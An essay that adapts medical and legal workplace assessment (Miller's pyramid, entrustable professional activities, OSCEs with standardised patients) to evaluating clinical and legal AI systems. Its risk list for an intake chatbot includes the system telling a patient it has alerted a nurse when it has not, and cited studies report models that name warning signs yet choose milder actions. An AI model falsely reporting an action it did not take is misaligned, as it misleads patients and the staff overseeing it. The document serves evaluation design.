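# Workplace-based assessment from medicine and law as a template for evaluating AI

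## What workplace-based assessment is and what it assumes about the candidate

Workplace-based assessment means judging a professional by observed or documented work rather than by a written exam. In medicine, a supervisor may watch a trainee take a patient's history, question her about notes she wrote last week, or collect ratings from the nurses on her ward. Hospitals and medical schools use these judgements to decide what she may do next and how much supervision she needs. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* argues for extending this graduated responsibility to AI systems, so that a hospital or school might trust a tool with one task and supervise it closely on another. However, educators designed these methods for people, and the methods depend on things that are true of people.

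### Why medicine added observation to exams

*Faculty and the Observation of Trainees’ Clinical Skills* (Holmboe, 2004) reports that for decades senior doctors accepted the history and examination findings that trainees presented on ward rounds without ever watching them take a history or examine a patient. A trainee could therefore confidently report a heart murmur that nobody had heard. When researchers checked these skills, they found many failings that a multiple-choice exam cannot detect. The paper cites a 1983 report in which residents (doctors in specialist training) made at least one physical examination error in 58% of patients, and a later study in which primary care physicians asked only 59% of the essential history questions.

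Even so, direct observation was rare. In a field trial of a new clinical skills exam for American licensing, nearly 40% of 858 medical students said faculty had watched them four times or fewer in all of medical school as they took a history and examined a patient. Norcini and Burch (2007), in *Workplace-based assessment as an educational tool*, describe one remedy, the mini clinical evaluation exercise (mini-CEX), which the American Board of Internal Medicine proposed in 1995. A supervisor watches a short encounter with a real patient, rates it on a form and gives feedback.

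Theory was also an obstacle to assessing candidates at work. *A history of assessment in medical education* (Schuwirth and van der Vleuten, 2020) describes how, from the 1960s, examiners borrowed methods from psychological testing and tried to remove human judgement from assessment. Later research showed that scores were unstable mainly because examiners used too few cases, not because their judgements were subjective. Doing well on one case only weakly predicts how the same person will do on another. If good sampling mattered more than standardisation, assessment could return to the ward.

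Law also relies on supervised work. In law school clinics, students advise real clients under a licensed lawyer's supervision. Future solicitors in England and Wales traditionally spent two years in a firm under a training contract. Since 2021 they can instead complete two years of qualifying work experience and pass a central exam. Most American states require no such period and license candidates on the basis of a degree, a written bar exam and a character check, though a few now let graduates qualify through supervised practice. Law teachers also assess the work students produce. Norcini and Burch cite a legal skills course in which students wrote contracts and drafted legislation for a portfolio, which their peers and tutor reviewed before class. Students' preparation time doubled.

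### Miller's pyramid

The usual framework for classifying these methods comes from the psychologist George Miller's *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990). It has four levels, from lowest to highest: the candidate *knows* the facts, *knows how* to apply them, *shows how* in a staged setting, and *does* the work with real patients. Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith match a type of test to each level in *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (2019), and the other tools fit in as follows.

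| Level | What the assessor finds out | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Whether the candidate recalls facts | Multiple-choice exams |
| Knows how | Whether she can apply them to a case on paper | Essays, clinical problem-solving questions |
| Shows how | Whether she can do the task in a staged setting | Standardised patients or clients (people trained to play the same case the same way for every candidate); the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE (a circuit of timed stations, many with such patients) |
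| Does | What she does in ordinary work | Mini-CEX; chart-stimulated recall and its British form, case-based discussion (interviews about the candidate's own patient records); multisource feedback (ratings from colleagues, other staff and patients); portfolios of real work; hospitals' focused and ongoing reviews of a practitioner's work |

Hospitals draw on evidence from several levels for credentialing, which is the check of a doctor's training, licence and record, and for privileging, which is permission to perform particular procedures. Supervisors do the same when deciding whether to hand a trainee an entrustable professional activity, a defined unit of work such as admitting a patient. *Entrustment Decision Making* (ten Cate, Carraccio and colleagues, 2021) proposed a fifth level, "trusted", for this decision, because a supervisor who hands over the activity accepts a risk and relies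 on a prediction of how the trainee will handle situations in which nobody has yet seen her work.

The table makes these placements look neater than they are. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, holds that observation belongs at the top level, "does", only if it is routine or covert, since otherwise it recreates a test. By that standard, a mini-CEX with the supervisor at the bedside falls somewhat short, while a visit from an unannounced standardised patient qualifies. Observation also doesn't show the candidate's reasoning. Witheridge and colleagues point out that a student can ask the right questions and name the right disease for bad reasons. Interviews about past cases are meant to fill that gap.

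Evidence about AI has been most plentiful at the bottom of Miller's pyramid. The review *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* reports that OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview scored 96% on MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing exam. The review also cites a search that found four studies of language models at work in clinics. Researchers have since begun to sort AI results by Miller's levels, as *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) does for medical reasoning.

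### Competence and performance

Assessors call what a doctor can do in a test *competence* and what she does at work *performance*. *The relationship between competence and performance* (Rethans, Norcini and colleagues, 2002) uses this distinction to define the two kinds of assessment. The case for assessing doctors at work depends on competence and performance differing, and Norcini acknowledged that the superiority of workplace evidence was a "sensible but still unproved assumption".

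Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991), in *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, had by then tested the same doctors on the same cases in both settings. They wrote to all 442 general practitioners in the Dutch province of Limburg; 137 agreed to take part, and 34 completed both halves. First, four standardised patients, with headache, diarrhoea, shoulder pain or diabetes, visited each doctor during normal surgery hours, and no doctor spotted one. Five months later the doctors saw the same four cases, played by different people, at the medical school, where they were told to do their best and were under no time pressure. Both times, the patients recorded the doctor's actions on a checklist drawn from national standards of care.

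The doctors took an average of 81.8 actions across the four cases in the test, 49% more than the 54.7 they took in their own surgeries. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.04), so how much a doctor did in the test did not predict how much they did at work.

Many of the extra actions doctors took in the test were ones the standards class as superfluous. These rose from 9.1 at work to 20.3 in the test, while obligatory actions rose from 37.1 to 49.1 out of a possible 68. The four consultations together took 55.6 minutes in the test and 38.7 at work. Rethans and colleagues therefore built another score, the share of a doctor's actions that were obligatory, divided by the time taken. On that score the correlation between test and practice was 0.45, and 0.77 without the diabetes case, which the doctors said they would normally spread over several visits. The paper concludes that a test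 can predict practice if it takes efficiency and time into account.

That reading seems generous. The share of obligatory actions on its own hardly correlated, whereas the length of the consultation on its own correlated at 0.49, so what carried over from test to surgery may mostly have been the doctor's pace. The −0.04 is also imprecise. With 34 doctors, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.3, and the paper concedes that four cases per doctor are too few to generalise from. The evidence for the difference in level is much stronger than the evidence for the absence of any correlation.

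Counting actions can also mislead. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* reports on 97 visits in rural China by standardised patients with diabetes. Clinicians completed 17% of the recommended questions and examinations, yet about four in five of the diagnoses they gave were diabetes. Only a third of their treatment plans were correct.

A supervisor's rating is not necessarily good evidence just because it was given in a workplace. The strongest evidence against relying on supervisors comes from *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024), which followed 6,898 newly trained American hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification exam had a 7-day death rate 8.0% lower, in relative terms, than patients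 of those in the bottom quarter. The doctors' ratings from the end of residency were not associated with any of the outcomes. One possible reason is that the raters had seen too little of the residents' work or observed it poorly. Holmboe describes an experiment in which faculty watching a scripted video of a marginal resident missed 68% of the errors.

### Formative and summative, reliable and valid

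In *formative* assessment, a supervisor watches a trainee work, then tells them what to change to help them learn. *Summative* assessment ends in a decision, such as pass or fail. Most workplace tools began as formative. British surgical training still treats them that way, and ISCP's *Guidance on using workplace-based assessment* states that no single assessment is a pass or fail event. In Canada, according to the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada's *workplace based assessment*, a competence committee reviews many low-stakes observations together. People evaluating an AI system usually want a decision, so they are borrowing tools designed mostly for coaching. Norcini and Burch doubt that the tools suit national high-stakes use, because supervisors' relationships with trainees can influence what the supervisors report.

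*Reliability* is how reproducible scores are. *General overview of the theories used in assessment*, a guide for medical teachers, gives the classical formula O = T + e, where O is the observed score, T is the candidate's true score and e is an error. If a trainee would have scored quite differently with another patient or another supervisor, e is large, and one observation gives a poor estimate of T.

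*Validity* is the extent to which an assessment measures what it is supposed to measure. The guide breaks the argument for validity into steps, using blood pressure as an example. A doctor turns the sounds in a stethoscope into a number, repeats the reading in case the patient has just run up the stairs, infers the state of the heart and vessels, and combines that with other signs to infer health. An assessor goes through the same steps to get from one observed consultation to the conclusion that a doctor is competent, and any step can fail, even in a realistic assessment. The guide argues that reviewing a doctor's charts, test orders and referrals may be a more valid check on daily practice than sitting in on consultations, because doctors behave differently when observed.

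An assessment instrument is valid only for a given purpose. When a mini-CEX form works for residents, the argument for its validity is based on residents. Anyone using the form to assess an AI system has to make a new argument, starting with what the candidate is.

### The AI system as candidate

Here the candidate is a fixed version of a whole system, made up of a model (the trained network) and its prompts, tools and data access. The prompts include the standing instructions that a hospital or firm places before every conversation. The tools are programs the model can call, such as a drug-interaction checker. Data access determines which records the model can read.

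A system that drafts discharge summaries may no longer be the same system whose summaries assessors graded last month. The vendor may have swapped in a newer model. A ward manager may have edited the prompt to ask for shorter summaries, and the summaries have started to omit allergies. The IT department may have cut the link to the pharmacy record, leaving the system to list medicines from the admission note.

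A doctor is still the same doctor when her hospital buys new software. The Cambridge Model, as Rethans and his co-authors called it in 2002, treats performance as competence plus influences from the individual, such as health, and from the system, such as facilities and practice time. Assessors can assess a doctor separately from those influences. In an AI system, however, the counterparts of facilities are part of the candidate, because the deployed model always works with some prompt and some set of records.

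Not every change matters, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to the size of its effect, so the evaluator has to keep the old cases and run them again. The evaluator also has to record the exact configuration at the time of assessment and get the vendor to agree not to update it without notice. Two hospitals that buy the same product but connect it to different records may have two different candidates to assess. Even a frozen version can answer the same case differently on two runs, which adds to e.

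### What the methods assume

Six assumptions about the candidate lie behind the tools in the table. They hold well enough for people that assessors seldom state them.

1. It is the same person tomorrow. *A junior doctor who managed sepsis well on Monday brings the same training to Thursday's shift.* With an AI system this holds only while somebody keeps the configuration fixed.

2. Related skills go together. *A doctor who can explain a biopsy result clearly can probably explain a change of tablets.* This is only partly true even of people. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten report that human performance carries over poorly from one clinical problem to another but surprisingly well from one test format to another: students' results on a written test of clinical skills matched their results in an actual OSCE. That second finding is what lets an examiner read a paper score as a hint about behaviour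 at the bedside, and it is a finding about students. An AI system may write a lucid letter about the wrong drug.

3. Earlier training and exams vouch for what nobody observes. *No one checks that a new surgeon can read a basic blood test, because medical school covered it.* Gray and colleagues' result supports this for doctors, all of whom had also been through residency. An AI system can pass the same exam without the years on the wards that normally come with the pass. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* warns that such a model may still fail on local protocols, incomplete information or a patient's ambiguous story.

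4. It learns from feedback. *Told that she interrupted the patient, a trainee lets the next one finish.* Norcini and Burch cite a review of 41 studies of feedback on clinical performance, 74% of which found a benefit from feedback alone. A supervisor's comment to an AI system may change nothing beyond that conversation, unless the system stores it or somebody rewrites the prompt or retrains the model. Each of those remedies may produce a different candidate, which needs assessing afresh.

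5. It can be held to account. *A solicitor who misses a filing deadline answers to the client and to the regulator.* An AI system has no licence to lose, so accountability has to land on people, and *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* wants training to produce surgeons who remain responsible whether or not AI is available. Norcini's old difficulty with judging doctors by their patients' outcomes gets worse here. Care comes from teams, and with AI the team includes a vendor and whoever wrote the prompt.

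6. It serves one client at a time. *A doctor with a bad habit repeats it patient by patient, and a colleague may notice within the week.* An AI system can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of simultaneous conversations before anyone reads the first transcript. The evaluator gains something from this as well, since she can put the same system through more simulated cases in an afternoon than a resident sees in a year.

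## Describing an AI's task as an entrustable professional activity

Once an evaluator has fixed the configuration of an AI system, she has to say what work she is assessing it for. "Helps with patient intake" is too vague for her to know which conversations to watch or what would count as a failure. Medical educators specify this kind of work as an entrustable professional activity (EPA), a unit of work that a supervisor hands over to a trainee.

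### From competencies to units of work

Olle ten Cate, a professor of medical education at Utrecht, proposed entrustable professional activities (EPAs) in 2005. Medical schools were then assessing long lists of separate competencies to try to ensure that every graduate met a minimum standard. Ten Cate and Taylor, in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, explain that competencies can be too detached from clinical duties to assess well. A medical licence has the opposite problem, because it covers more work than any educator can oversee. An EPA such as "Managing patients with cataract" is small enough for an educator to observe but still a meaningful part of clinical work.

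An EPA is a piece of work, such as removing gallbladders. Competencies are the qualities a person needs to do that work, which for the surgeon include manual skill, judgement and perhaps some tact in discussing whether to operate. The distinction is convenient for AI because an evaluator can define the work without first settling whether a system "has" clinical judgement.

Ten Cate and Taylor add that an EPA must be a real contribution to care that "does not have to be checked again". A student's list of possible diagnoses is a useful exercise, but not an EPA, if a supervisor always reviews it before anyone acts on it. A supervisor who lets a student nurse take and record a temperature without a second check has entrusted her with something, however small.

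The best-known list comes from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which published *Core Entrustable Professional Activities for Entering Residency* in 2014. The list names 13 activities that every new resident should be able to do on the first day without a supervisor in the room. Ten medical schools then tried them out. Amiel, Ryan and colleagues (2022), in *Core Entrustable Professional Activities for Entering Residency*, report that trained groups at six of the schools made 4,948 mock decisions about 773 graduating students.

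| Core EPA | Student ready | Group could not decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take a history and examine the patient | 69% | 11% |
| 2. Rank the possible diagnoses | 64% | 18% |
| 3. Recommend and interpret common tests | 41% | 19% |
| 4. Enter and discuss orders and prescriptions | 7% | 24% |
| 5. Document an encounter in the record | 62% | 11% |
| 6. Present a case orally | 77% | 8% |
| 7. Form clinical questions and find evidence | 74% | 7% |
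| 8. Give or receive a patient handover | 8% | 28% |
| 9. Work in an interprofessional team | 57% | 13% |
| 10. Recognise a patient who needs urgent care and start it | 3% | 21% |
| 11. Obtain informed consent | <1% | 58% |
| 12. Perform general procedures | 54% | 41% |
| 13. Identify system failures and improve safety | 0% | 49% |

The low figures partly reflect missing evidence, because students seldom get to do some of these activities and supervisors had recorded few observations. None of the ten schools felt ready to use such decisions for promotion or graduation. Residency programmes have gone further. *Use of entrustable professional activities for reliable overall entrustment decisions* (2026) uses ratings that committees at 48 American paediatric programmes gave residents on 17 EPAs twice a year.

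### The eight parts, written for an AI that takes histories

Suppose a primary-care clinic wants an AI system to question adults by text chat before an urgent visit and write a summary for the clinician. Ten Cate and Taylor divide a full EPA description into eight parts. The clinic could fill them in as follows, replacing the illustrative numbers with its own.

The activity's title should read like a line in a job description, use the "-ing" form and the plural, and not mention anyone's ability. Ten Cate and Taylor object to the AAMC's "Give or receive a patient handover" because "or" leaves it unclear whether a trainee is cleared to do both. For software, the title should also omit the product's name, since several products or versions may be candidates for the same work.

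> *Title.* Taking histories from adults before urgent primary-care visits.

The second part, specification and limitations, works like the inclusion and exclusion criteria of a clinical trial. Much of it can go unwritten for a trainee, who already knows that taking a history doesn't include changing the patient's tablets. For software, the clinic has to write down the version, what data it can access, which patients are excluded and when it must hand over to a human.

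> *Specification.* The task begins when a patient with an urgent booking opens the chat. It ends when the clinician receives the summary or a human takes over. It covers the main concern, its onset and course, related symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and allergies, and a check of the summary with the patient. *Limitations.* The system does not diagnose, reassure, give treatment advice or change the booking. It is not for under-18s, pregnant patients, people writing on someone else's behalf, or conversations in languages other than English. *Version and data.* The version is the model release, prompt, settings and tools in the clinic's register on the day of assessment. The system can read the problem list, medicines and allergies, and can write only to the intake form. *Handover.* If the patient reports anything on the clinic's emergency list, the system stops asking questions, shows emergency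 instructions and sends the duty nurse an alert with the transcript. If the patient falls under an exclusion, asks for a person, or describes something the system cannot interpret, it passes the conversation to the nurse. If the nurse does not open an alert within two minutes, the clinic's software phones her.

The last sentence is there because a handover needs someone to receive it. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a template for writing requirements for AI agents, also separates conditions for success from conditions for stopping. Its example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges, must stop when chart data have been missing for two hours, when a system is unavailable or when a clinician overrides it. A trainee who cannot find the chart will usually tell someone, but an agent may wait indefinitely or carry on without it.

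Ten Cate and Taylor added the third part, risks in case of failure, to an earlier version of the format. Assessors tend to think about how a fail would affect the trainee, and they pass weak candidates by default. A written list of harms makes them think about the patient. For history-taking, *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* distinguishes two errors that need different fixes. The system may never ask about a concern, or its summary may omit one the patient stated. A summary can also change the meaning of what it includes, turning "I think this is anxiety" into "Symptoms caused by anxiety." The article cites a study in which GPT-4 left clinically relevant information out of 47% of its summaries of 100 emergency department notes. The study used an older model to condense existing notes, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a current intake system would err, but it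 is a reason to check summaries against transcripts.

> *Risks.* An emergency goes unnoticed while the patient waits at home. The system fails to ask about the main problem, or drops or distorts an answer. It tells the patient that it has alerted a nurse when it has not. A fault in the prompt affects every patient until someone finds it. False alarms overwhelm the duty nurse.

The fourth part names the most relevant competency domains, which link the task to whatever list of competencies a school uses. The AAMC's panel picked seven competencies for taking a history and examining a patient, including gathering essential information, communicating with patients and respecting privacy. It describes a student who is not yet ready as working through a template whatever the complaint and treating every piece of information as equally important, a description that would also fit a poor chatbot.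 Software that is good at one skill may be bad at a related one, so the clinic should score each domain separately.

> *Competency domains.* Gathering information, recognising urgency, communication, respect for privacy. A high score in one does not offset a low score in another.

The fifth element of the description is the required knowledge, skills, attitudes and experiences. A trainee might need to complete a rotation, pass an exam and perform a minimum number of procedures. Ten Cate and Taylor think such minimums are reasonable but warn against treating them as proof of competence. They cite a study in which it took 500 colonoscopies before every gastroenterology fellow reached a 90% success rate, although the usual requirement was 140 supervised procedures. A vendor's claim that its AI has held a million conversations deserves the same caution, especially if earlier versions held most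 of them. Required attitudes have to be described as behaviour that a reader can find in a transcript.

> *Required knowledge and experience.* The AI must know suitable questions to ask about the clinic's 30 most common urgent complaints and the emergencies that resemble them. It must tell patients that it is software and must not press a patient who declines to answer. Its current version must have completed the clinic's full test set.

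Ten Cate and Taylor want the sixth part of the description, information sources, to list several kinds of evidence and roughly how much is needed. For most of its smaller EPAs, Utrecht's medical school requires two recent satisfactory observations and two satisfactory discussions with the student. Ten Cate and Taylor insist that experts still make the decision, because they have seen committees do harm by calculating competence from counts. For an AI system, simulated cases can include emergencies too rare to wait for.

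> *Information sources.* A clinic committee weighs five sources together: tests with simulated patients, including emergencies and people the system should turn away; clinicians' ratings of real conversations; comparisons of summaries with transcripts; the alert log; and comments from patients and nurses.

The seventh part gives the supervision level expected at each stage of training, on a scale from only observing to supervising others. Software doesn't go through years of training, so stages of deployment have to take their place.

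> *Supervision.* Testing involves no real patients. In the first month, a nurse follows every conversation live. After that, if the committee agrees, a nurse is on call and the clinician confirms the main points with the patient.

The last part of the description is how long entrustment lasts if the person does not practise. People's skills fade at different speeds for different tasks. A frozen AI system doesn't lose skill through disuse, but an update can change it, so *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* requires rerunning every boundary and escalation test after a model upgrade and getting a clinician's sign-off.

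> *Expiry.* The entrustment expires after six months, or sooner if there is any change to the model, prompt, settings, tools or record access, or if the clinic changes its emergency list or starts serving a different group of patients.

The clinician will see the patient and can repeat most of the questions, so the history gets a second check, but the decision to raise an alarm may not. If the patient is typing at home in the evening and the system misses the signs of a heart attack, nobody else is reading the conversation. The part the system does alone therefore resembles the AAMC's tenth activity more than its first, and the pilot groups judged only 3% of students ready for the tenth.

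### A demand letter for an unpaid debt

A law firm could use the same format for "Drafting demand letters for unpaid business debts". The task begins once the firm has accepted the client and ends when a draft reaches the supervising lawyer, with every figure linked to the invoice or contract clause behind it. The system can read only that client's file, and it cannot send anything. It hands the matter back if the deadline for suing is close, or if the debtor disputes the debt, has a lawyer, is insolvent or turns out to be an individual, since different rules may apply to individuals. In England, for example, a business claiming a debt from an individual must normally allow 30 days for a reply before it sues.

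The main risks are a wrong sum and a threat that the client cannot lawfully carry out. The relevant competencies are reading contracts, calculating interest and writing plainly, and the system needs the firm's template and the current interest rules. The firm could gather evidence by having lawyers grade drafts based on closed files, some of which should involve a disputed debt. A lawyer reads and signs each letter at every stage, and the permission lapses when the model, the template or the law changes.

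If she checks every line, the system is only doing an exercise in ten Cate and Taylor's sense. More likely, she will read the letter without checking the interest calculation, and so entrust the system with the arithmetic. The description should state which parts she checks.

### How descriptions go wrong

A task can be described too broadly to assess by observation. "Handling collections" covers letters, phone calls, settlements and lawsuits, and no set of observed cases would support a single decision about all of it. The AAMC's thirteenth activity, on system failures and safety, may be too broad, since the pilot groups could not decide in 49% of cases and found no student ready. But they also could not decide in 58% of cases on informed consent, which is a specific task, so lack of opportunity probably matters at least as much as breadth.

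"Asking about allergies" is too narrow. It is easy to observe, but nobody would deploy a system to do only that, and ten Cate and Taylor would reserve formal decisions for whole tasks that someone can carry out independently. An evaluator could approve a system on twenty such fragments without seeing whether it can decide which ones to use with a particular patient.

The most common fault in descriptions of AI tasks may be that they don't state the task's limits. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) examined 557 "skills", packages of instructions that equip an AI agent for a particular kind of work. Only 163 of them (29%) included an explicit disclaimer or statement of scope.

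Several groups have tried to draw these boundaries. In 2025, *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, applied EPAs to AI tools used for educational tasks such as screening medical school applications. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* builds on their proposal, also within education. Issenberg and his co-authors instead reconsidered the AAMC's list for students who will work alongside AI, so the student is still the one being assessed.

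For patient care, *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) defines an AI's tasks using 58 physician competencies, which risks confusing the person with the work again. It also points to MedHELM, an evaluation framework whose 121 medical tasks, in categories such as writing clinical notes, are closer to EPA titles. *BehaviorSFT* (2025) borrows the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a system may act. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) is closer to a professional's scope of practice. In its design, each skill has registered boundaries, a separate layer of software decides whether the agent may take the step it proposes, and autonomy is a "bounded, revocable permission".

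### Whether AI systems recognise cases outside the task

Under an EPA, the trainee has to notice when a case falls outside the limitations, however carefully the clinic has written them. Before any entrustment decision, the AAMC wants it on record that the student is trustworthy and knows her limits well enough to seek help. Ten Cate and Taylor suggest asking her, "what will you do when you don't know what to do?" A language model can answer that question very well without acting accordingly, so the evaluator needs to see what it does when it gets a case outside its limitations.

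In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably five models chose whether to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate to a human. They wrote 40 healthcare scenarios and turned them into 400 episodes by removing a fact, adding an outdated summary, introducing a contradiction or having a warning sign arrive late. In the prompt, they asked the model to look for these problems and stated that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one. The models still missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations. The best model chose an acceptable action in 97% of the unaltered episodes and 78% of those with a contradiction.

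The models often mentioned the warning sign in their stated reasons but then chose a milder action than the case called for. One model asked for clarification in 70% of the episodes that called for escalation. An evaluator who only asked the model to explain the case would miss this failure to act on the sign.

All five were small open-weight models, with at most 9.7 billion parameters, so the miss rates don't carry over to the strongest systems. A single author also set the correct actions without clinicians' review. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon tested a wider range of models in *PatientAgentBench*. They ran ten models through 1,200 conversations with simulated patients, in which the models could book appointments and manage prescriptions. A panel of language models graded the results, and its scores mostly fell within a point of clinicians' on a five-point scale. Pass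 rates for triage, which meant judging urgency and the care needed, ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. The models often carried out an administrative request, such as a booking, without first asking about symptoms. The leading models failed on clinical safety and the accuracy of their actions in only 1–3% of cases, but those failures included leaving out crisis resources in an emergency.

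Better models clearly help, though a triage failure in roughly one conversation in eight is a lot for a system whose conversations nobody reads as they happen. One possible safeguard is for the system to hand over to a human whenever it is unsure. Zheng and colleagues tried asking models how sure they were, but this did not work, because average stated confidence was between 83% and 95% and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) had more success by measuring how far successive versions of the system's learned prompt agreed. In one group of patients, the system's first recommendation exactly matched the reference answer in 70% of all cases, and in 94% of the third on which it was most confident. A clinic using that cut-off would send the other two-thirds to a human. The result also concerns hard cases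 within a task, and the prompt versions may still agree about a patient who should never have been in the chat.

Zheng and colleagues also tried fixed rules that searched the text for danger phrases, contradictions and missing facts. These rules cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24% but caused more false alarms. One false alarm occurred because the rules matched "arm" and "numb" inside "pharmacy, lot number". When the researchers reworded 30 test phrases, the rules caught none of them.

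In the history-taking system, the clinic can take some decisions away from the model. Ordinary software can check a patient's age against the record before the chat opens, and an emergency button can stay on the screen during the chat. But the model still has to recognize chest pain when a patient describes it as "a bit of a tight feeling since lunch". The test set needs many such descriptions in patients' own words, and the evaluator should count how often they trigger the alert to the nurse.

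## Testing AI with simulated patients and clients

A clinic needs to know whether its chat intake system will alert the nurse to a heart attack before a patient having one uses it. Medical schools have a similar problem with students, and they solve it by using actors as standardised patients in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE).

### How examiners build an OSCE

Ronald Harden and colleagues in Dundee described the first OSCE in *Assessment of clinical competence using objective structured examination* (1975). In the traditional clinical exam, a student's mark depended heavily on which patient and which examiner she got. Harden had students rotate round 18 stations in a hospital ward, spending about five minutes at each. A student might take a history at one station and answer questions about her findings at the next. The examiners agreed the marking scheme in advance.

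An exam board now usually starts with a blueprint, a grid with skills along one side and kinds of patient problem along the other. Each station covers a cell or two, so the board can see if it has planned four stations on chest pain and none on sick children. The clinic could make a similar grid for its intake system, with its 30 most common urgent complaints along one side and the system's tasks along the other, such as taking an ordinary history, detecting an emergency or turning away someone under 18. The clinic won't fill every cell, but the grid will show which combinations it hasn't tested.

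The script for a station gives the actor an opening line, the facts she volunteers and the facts she reveals only if the candidate asks. Trainers rehearse actors who play the same role together and compare their recordings. Candidates get different exams if one actor mentions unprompted that the pain started on the stairs and another waits to be asked.

Examiners score most stations in two ways. A checklist records whether the candidate did particular things, such as asking when the pain began. A global rating is the examiner's overall judgement on a short scale. Checklists can penalise expertise, although they look more objective. In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), 14 senior medical students, 14 residents and 14 experienced family doctors each interviewed two standardised patients. The experienced doctors got the best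 global ratings but the worst checklist scores, presumably because they needed to ask fewer questions.

Many boards combine the two scores to set a pass mark, using borderline regression. For each station they plot candidates' checklist scores against their global ratings, draw the straight line that fits best, and read off the checklist score at the "borderline" rating. Suppose six candidates take a chest-pain station (a real exam would have far more):

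| Candidate | Global rating | Checklist score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (fail) | 8 |
| B | 2 (borderline) | 10 |
| C | 2 (borderline) | 12 |
| D | 3 (pass) | 13 |
| E | 3 (pass) | 15 |
| F | 4 (good) | 17 |

The best-fitting line is checklist score = 5 + 3 × global rating. A borderline candidate has a rating of 2, so the pass mark is 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. B fails the station and C passes.

Suppose a chatbot takes the same station. It asks about everything and scores 17, but the examiner rates it borderline because it asked the one urgent question after thirty routine ones. If the board includes the chatbot in the calculation, the pass mark rises to just over 12 and C fails, so the board should set the mark using human candidates alone. Even then, the chatbot scores well above the pass mark despite its borderline rating. The method assumes that checklist scores and overall quality rise together,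 which is roughly true of students but not of this chatbot. An evaluator should therefore require an AI system to reach a minimum on both.

### Standardised clients in law

SQE2, the second part of the central exam for solicitors in England and Wales, tests legal skills at 16 stations, 12 written and 4 oral. In two of the oral stations, the candidate has 10 minutes to read the papers, 25 to interview a client and 25 to write a note of the meeting with a legal analysis. A trained assessor plays the client and grades the interview, but only for skills such as listening and winning the client's trust. A solicitor marks the note, including the law. The other two oral stations test advocacy, with a solicitor playing the judge.

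Splitting the marking this way makes sense, because a client can tell whether a lawyer listened to her but usually can't tell whether the advice was right. In *Valuing What Clients Think*, Barton, Cunningham and colleagues (2006) found that standardised clients at Glasgow graded law students' interviews about as reliably as tutors did.

A law firm could test an AI system in the same way before letting it question clients about unpaid debts. The actor would play a supplier whose customer has not paid several invoices, and would mention only if asked that the customer had complained about the goods. If the system never asks, it will draft a demand letter for a disputed debt when it should have handed the matter back to a lawyer. But most published simulations of AI at work are medical.

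### AI and doctors with the same actors

The best-known trials are of Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language model system for medical conversations. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios. Actors playing patients had one typed consultation with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialists rated the transcripts and the proposed diagnoses. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and the specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 scales and the actors on 25 of 26.

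Google's researchers have since extended the design in *Advancing conversational diagnostic AI with multimodal reasoning* (2026), in which actors in 105 scenarios could also send skin photographs, heart tracings and documents. Specialists rated AMIE above primary care physicians on 7 of 9 scales for handling this material and on 29 of 32 other scales.

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a system closer to the clinic's intake system. Their version of AMIE took a history and drafted a summary and a plan, but gave no individual medical advice. A physician reviewed the drafts and could edit them before anything reached the patient. Across 60 scenarios, AMIE took better histories and wrote better summaries than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and physicians who worked under the same restriction. The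 restriction may have hurt the clinicians more, since they were used to reassuring and advising patients and had to hold back.

A fourth study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026), compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios that each ran over several visits. AMIE's management plans were as good as the physicians' overall, more precise about tests and treatments, and closer to clinical guidelines. However, the guidelines were British and the physicians practised in Canada and India, which a referee raised in the published reviews of the manuscript, then titled *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026).

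Another referee read some of the physicians' conversations and doubted that they were a fair baseline. In a case of rheumatoid arthritis, the physician had jumped to a conclusion without asking any further questions. The referee showed the transcript to colleagues, who also found it worrying. One poor consultation doesn't invalidate a study of 100 scenarios, but a finding that an AI is better than physicians depends on how well those physicians performed. Evaluators should therefore ask to see the human transcripts as well as the AI's.

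The physicians also had to consult by live text chat, which few doctors are used to, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge. A language model can produce a long, polished, sympathetic paragraph in seconds, so the empathy ratings may partly reflect how quickly and fluently each could write.

One way to test an AI with simulated patients is to have a person speak for it. In Huang, Hsieh and Chang's *Performance Comparison of Junior Residents and ChatGPT* (2024), five computer science students asked standardised patients only the questions ChatGPT produced, reading them from a screen the patients couldn't see. Five junior residents took the same ten stations. With GPT-4, the students' median checklist score was 15, the same as the residents'.

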